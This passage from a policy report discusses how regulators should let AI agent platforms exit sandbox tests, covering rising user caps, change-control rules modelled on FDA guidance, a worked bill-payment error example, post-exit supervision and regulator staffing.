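At the end of a test, the regulator can grant a full licence, grant a licence with a cap on users that rises as evidence comes in, extend the test, or close the service. The rising cap suits most agent platforms best because some of their harms appear only at scale, and the firm will probably replace the model behind its agents within months. The test results go out of date as the platform starts to grow, so the regulator has to keep monitoring it, usually with a small staff.

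### Choosing an exit

A full licence makes sense if the test was large enough to rule out the harms that matter and those harms do not depend on the platform's size. An agent that only books restaurant tables might qualify, but one that pays bills would not, because a larger platform attracts more fraud.

Britain already uses rising caps for firms that want to trade or settle digital securities. In the FCA's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)*, a firm first tests its system, then does live business under initial limits, then grows, and may finally get full authorisation. Under draft guidance from the Bank of England, a firm's limit can rise only if the whole sandbox stays within an overall limit. An overall limit would also be useful for AI agents, because platforms that run on the same model may all fail at once.

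Each rise in the cap should depend on evidence rather than a set schedule. The firm should first show that harm at the current size is below the agreed rate and that its compensation money will cover the new users. If its logs are incomplete, the cap should stay where it is. For a commerce or social platform that needs no licence, the cap would have to come from an agreement or a new law.

Extending a test is worthwhile if somebody can name a question that more time would answer, such as whether users notice an unwanted yearly renewal. The extension also needs an end date, or the firm may operate under temporary terms for years, as Canada's crypto platforms did. According to the World Bank, Colombia's financial regulator gives firms that finish its sandbox a two-year licence before deciding whether to change the rules permanently.

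A test should end in closure if the product has reached its stopping number or the firm cannot explain what went wrong. The firm will usually ask for an extension instead.

A firm that leaves a sandbox under the EU AI Act gets an exit report instead of a licence. Under Article 57, the report can speed up later checks on the product, but the authority may publish it only if the firm agrees. A firm with a bad report will probably refuse, so the authority should ask for consent before the test, when neither side knows the result. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission's draft rules would also require public annual reports on sandbox activities. These would help, though a yearly summary may not show which product failed or why.

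### How a platform outgrows its test

By the time a platform has a million users, it may differ greatly from the one that was tested. The start-up whose agents pay household bills might switch to a new model that reads ordinary bills better but unusual ones worse. It might add a tool that lets the agents apply for credit when an account runs short, so a mistake could now put a user in debt. It might partner with an online marketplace and add thousands of payees that nobody has checked. It might also start taking commission from energy suppliers, which would give it a reason to steer users towards some of them.

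A start-up does not control every change to its product, because its model supplier can update or withdraw the model. The MHRA found in the AI Airlock that a change in the model alone can significantly shift a product's behaviour, and that products built on language models may take on functions outside their purpose unless actively prevented. A start-up should fix the model version by contract if it can, and otherwise rerun a standard set of tests every week.

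### Borrowing from the rules for medical software

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some software changes approved in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides the plan into a description of each change, a method for developing and testing it with pass marks fixed beforehand, and an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

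One of the FDA's examples is a system that highlights possible cancers in medical images taken with an imaging drug. The maker retrains the software, which then processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy. The maker's plan allowed for this, so the maker only has to record the change. To use the system with a different dose of the drug, which the plan did not mention, the maker must submit a new application. Most changes to the plan also require one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

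Two details of the American rules would work well for agents. The FDA accepts only specific changes that the maker can test and that keep the product within its intended use, so a plan to make an agent "generally more helpful" would not qualify. When a maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan, it must use the version that existed before any planned changes. Agent platforms need a similar fixed baseline because small increases in errors compound. If each update could make errors 20% more common than in the previous version, errors could be six times as common after ten updates.

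The MHRA adds that the type of technical change does not determine how much it matters. Removing a doctor's confirmation step may greatly increase the risk without changing the model. Replacing the model may be a minor change if the new one belongs to the same family and reasons in a similar way, and a major one otherwise.

For agent platforms, the rules could look like this.

| Change | What should follow |
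|---|---|
| New wording or layout that does not affect users' choices | Firm records it |
| Urgent security repair | Firm makes it at once and reports it within a day |
| New version of the same model | Firm reruns the agreed tests and releases it in steps |
| Model from another family or supplier | Outsider runs the tests; user cap frozen until the results are in |
| Tool that gives agents new powers over money or private data | Review reopens |
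| Removal of a safeguard, such as user confirmation or a list of permitted payees | Review reopens |
| Access for agents from other platforms | Review reopens |
| New income from sellers or advertisers | Review reopens |
| Harm clearly above the rate in the test, whatever the cause | User cap frozen and review reopens |

The regulator can reopen the review without making the start-up repeat the whole test. The start-up could try its new payees with 1,000 users while everyone else keeps the old list. The regulator should define the last trigger by the harm to users, because a platform that handles millions of payments will produce statistically significant changes that are too small to matter.

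Firms will reasonably complain that these rules slow down improvements. The MHRA warns that makers who are unsure which changes need approval may apply for all of them, which delays useful updates. A short written list of which changes need approval avoids much of this delay.

### From 10,000 users to a million

Suppose the bill-paying start-up has completed a larger test and leaves the sandbox with 10,000 users, each with four bills a month. It immediately switches to a new model. The number of users then grows tenfold every six months and reaches a million after a year.

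The new model makes a mistake that the old one did not. It sometimes pays the company £85 when a bill says that the customer is £85 in credit. This happens with one bill in 2,000. The start-up would make about 110 wrong payments in the first three months, 470 in the first six months and 5,200 in the first year. The wrong payments over the year would total about £440,000.

In month eight, the start-up drops its list of permitted payees. A month later it passes 300,000 users, and fraudsters begin sending forged invoices to the users' agents.

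The table shows what each duty would reveal about the two problems, assuming users report one in ten wrong payments.

| Duty after exit | The model's mistake | The fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Report planned changes | Before the new model's release | In month eight, the risk but not the fraud |
| Run the new model on 10,000 saved bills | 99% chance of finding it before release | Nothing |
| Release the new model to 100 users for a month | 18% chance of finding it | Nothing |
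| Open the logs to the regulator | Within days, by comparing bills with payments | Within days, by looking for new accounts that many users suddenly pay |
| Have outsiders check 200 random bills a month | 45% chance within six months, 70% within a year | Only if they contact the payee |
| Report complaints and incidents | About two complaints in the first month, 20 a month by month six | When victims notice |
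| Publish results every quarter | After three months, if refunds rise visibly | After the first victims claim refunds |

Running the new model on saved bills is the best protection against the first problem and costs almost nothing, but it cannot reveal types of fraud that do not exist yet. The logs can reveal both problems if someone checks them for the right things. The program that compares bills with payments must not use the start-up's own model, because it may then misread the same bills.

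A fixed monthly sample of 200 bills is no more likely to reveal the mistake at a million users than at 10,000. A larger check before each rise in the cap would be more likely to find it. If outsiders checked 3,000 random bills each time, they would have a 78% chance of finding the mistake at the first rise and a 99% chance by the third. If the cap rose at 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 users, the first check would come after about three months.

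The compensation fund also has to grow. With a spending cap of £300 a month, 10,000 users could lose at most £3 million in a month. A £3 million fund would cover them all at exit, but would provide only £3 each for a million users. The start-up could buy insurance for most of the difference, and the regulator should see the policy before it raises the cap.

These duties should be temporary. After perhaps two years without a major change or rapid growth, the regulator could replace them with ordinary supervision.

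### What regulators can afford

*Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2020) draws on interviews with 40 regulators by the office of the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Almost two thirds of the regulators said they had significantly underestimated the resources needed to develop and run their sandboxes. One regulator in a developing economy had already spent 18 months on the design. The work took about six days from each of 10 to 15 senior managers, plus a three-day workshop for around 18 staff, which adds up to at least 114 working days, not counting the public consultation.

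One sandbox in a rich country had the equivalent of ten full-time staff, while another had a single person and achieved little as a result. India's central bank had four or five people on its sandbox. The FCA had nearly 100 working on financial technology, though not all of them on the sandbox. The World Bank put the cost of developing and running a sandbox at between $25,000 and $1 million.

Those figures date from about 2020, and regulators have published few totals since. The Digital Securities Sandbox gives some idea of current costs, because the firms that settle trades in it have to cover them. A&O Shearman (2024) reports a fee of £40,000 on approval and an estimated £85,000 a year for each firm. Few start-ups could pay that, so a regulator of agent platforms would need public money or a fee that rises with the number of users.

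Staff with the right skills are also scarce. The second phase of the AI Airlock attracted 51 applications for seven places, and participants still wanted the MHRA to have more technical AI expertise available. Marcelin wrote in April 2026 that EU countries had to recruit and train staff for their AI sandboxes without guidance from the Commission. The draft rules would have national authorities judge whether an applicant's project is economically viable, but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), doubts that they can always do so.

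Supervision after exit adds to the workload every year. Suppose a regulator admits ten platforms a year and spends 36 working days on each test, or 360 days a year in total. Eight of the ten leave with a licence, and each then needs one day of supervision a month for three years. By the end of the third year, supervising the earlier platforms takes another 288 days a year, so the regulator needs nearly twice as many staff for the same number of tests.

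The UN and Cambridge finding that most questions need no live test also suggests that running fewer live tests could save money. Singapore's financial regulator advised 140 organisations about its sandbox. Only 40 applied, and about 30 of those withdrew or went ahead without needing the sandbox, leaving roughly ten. Morocco's central bank decided against a sandbox partly because most of the firms that approached it already fitted the existing rules, and the others needed a change in banking law, which no sandbox could provide.

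But this finding covers only questions that somebody had thought to ask. A lawyer can tell a start-up whether it needs a licence, but can't predict whether users will stop reading their bills.

### Whether the regulator becomes the firm's champion

Allen argues that a regulator that picks firms for a sandbox becomes partly responsible for their success and turns into a "cheerleader". Its staff learn about the product mainly from the people selling it, and may adopt the firm's views if they lack the technical knowledge to question them. They may also be reluctant to share what they learn with other regulators backing rival firms.

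Regulators may hesitate to stop a product because doing so could make them look hostile to innovation or unsuccessful. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the concern is reasonable. Allen quotes Sarro's observation that Canadian regulators had the power to stop crypto platforms, but that using it might have undermined their efforts to look friendly to innovation. The FCA's measures of success create a similar pressure, because a case officer who stopped a dangerous product would make the figures look worse.

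Knight (2021), a supporter of sandboxes, recommends in *Fintech Sandboxes* that regulators admit firms broadly, give reasons for rejections, publish any guidance they give participants and not treat firms that stay out as suspect. These measures would largely answer rivals' complaints of favouritism, but they would do less to help a case officer who has to close a start-up after working with it for a year.

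Another reply is that ordinary supervisors also depend on firms for information, and that regulators find problems by working closely with firms. Utah's AI office, for example, challenged Doctronic's terms of service partway through the pilot. Closeness does not always make a regulator timid, but regulators should still guard against that risk.

The most useful safeguard is to separate the team that admits and advises firms from the team that decides on exit and enforcement. The second team should read the logs itself instead of relying on the first team's summary. A regulator with three sandbox staff cannot split them into two teams, but it could borrow inspectors from another department or agency. Agreeing on stopping rules before the test also helps.

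Outside evaluators of a sandbox for agents should check whether its tests missed any dangers. The MHRA hired the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate whether the second phase of the AI Airlock was meeting its objectives, what participants thought of it and how it could grow. These are sensible questions for a new programme, but they do not cover missed dangers. To find those, an evaluator should choose a sample of products that left the sandbox a year or two earlier, find out what harm they have caused since, and judge whether the test could have revealed it. Someone other than the sandbox team should appoint the evaluator, who should be free to publish the results.

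### Advice, licences and insurance

A regulator can also protect people without a sandbox. It can open an office that advises firms, rely on ordinary licences, or let the courts handle harm and require firms to carry liability insurance.

| Tool | What it catches best | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a live test | Harm that depends on how people use the product | Before a wide launch, if the test is large enough | Mostly the regulator; test users bear some risk |
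| Advice office | Misunderstood rules and obvious design faults | Often before the firm has built much | Regulator, at a low cost per firm |
| Ordinary licence | Unfit owners, too little capital, missing controls | Before launch, then at inspections | Firms, through fees and delay, and eventually customers |
| Liability with insurance | Losses large enough to be worth claiming | After the harm | Victims at first, then firms and insurers |

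Advice offices reach far more firms than sandboxes do, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that they often start with two or three staff. The Dutch office had helped around 600 firms when all the world's sandboxes together had supported about 100. Ahern similarly argues that sandboxes help a chosen few. But an adviser sees only what the firm describes, so an advice office would probably not have discovered the model that paid bills already in credit.

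Ordinary licences apply to every firm in the market, not only to volunteers. A regulator can keep costs down for small firms by setting lighter requirements for low-risk products. But it grants licences largely on the basis of plans and documents, before anyone knows how customers will behave.

An advantage of liability is that the regulator does not have to predict anything. An insurer may also demand logs and spending caps before it sells a policy, and raise the price after a bad year. Liability works well when a rent payment is lost, but badly when a shopping agent overpays by 4%, because users do not notice the loss and few would sue over it. A start-up may also have closed by the time a claim succeeds, so insurance should be compulsory and cover claims made after the firm has gone.

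A regulator with few staff should probably start with an advice office, require insurance where it has the power to, and save live tests for questions about how people behave. It can run a live test without a permanent sandbox. The World Bank reports that in 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications companies try out mobile money under close supervision, and issued general rules five years later.
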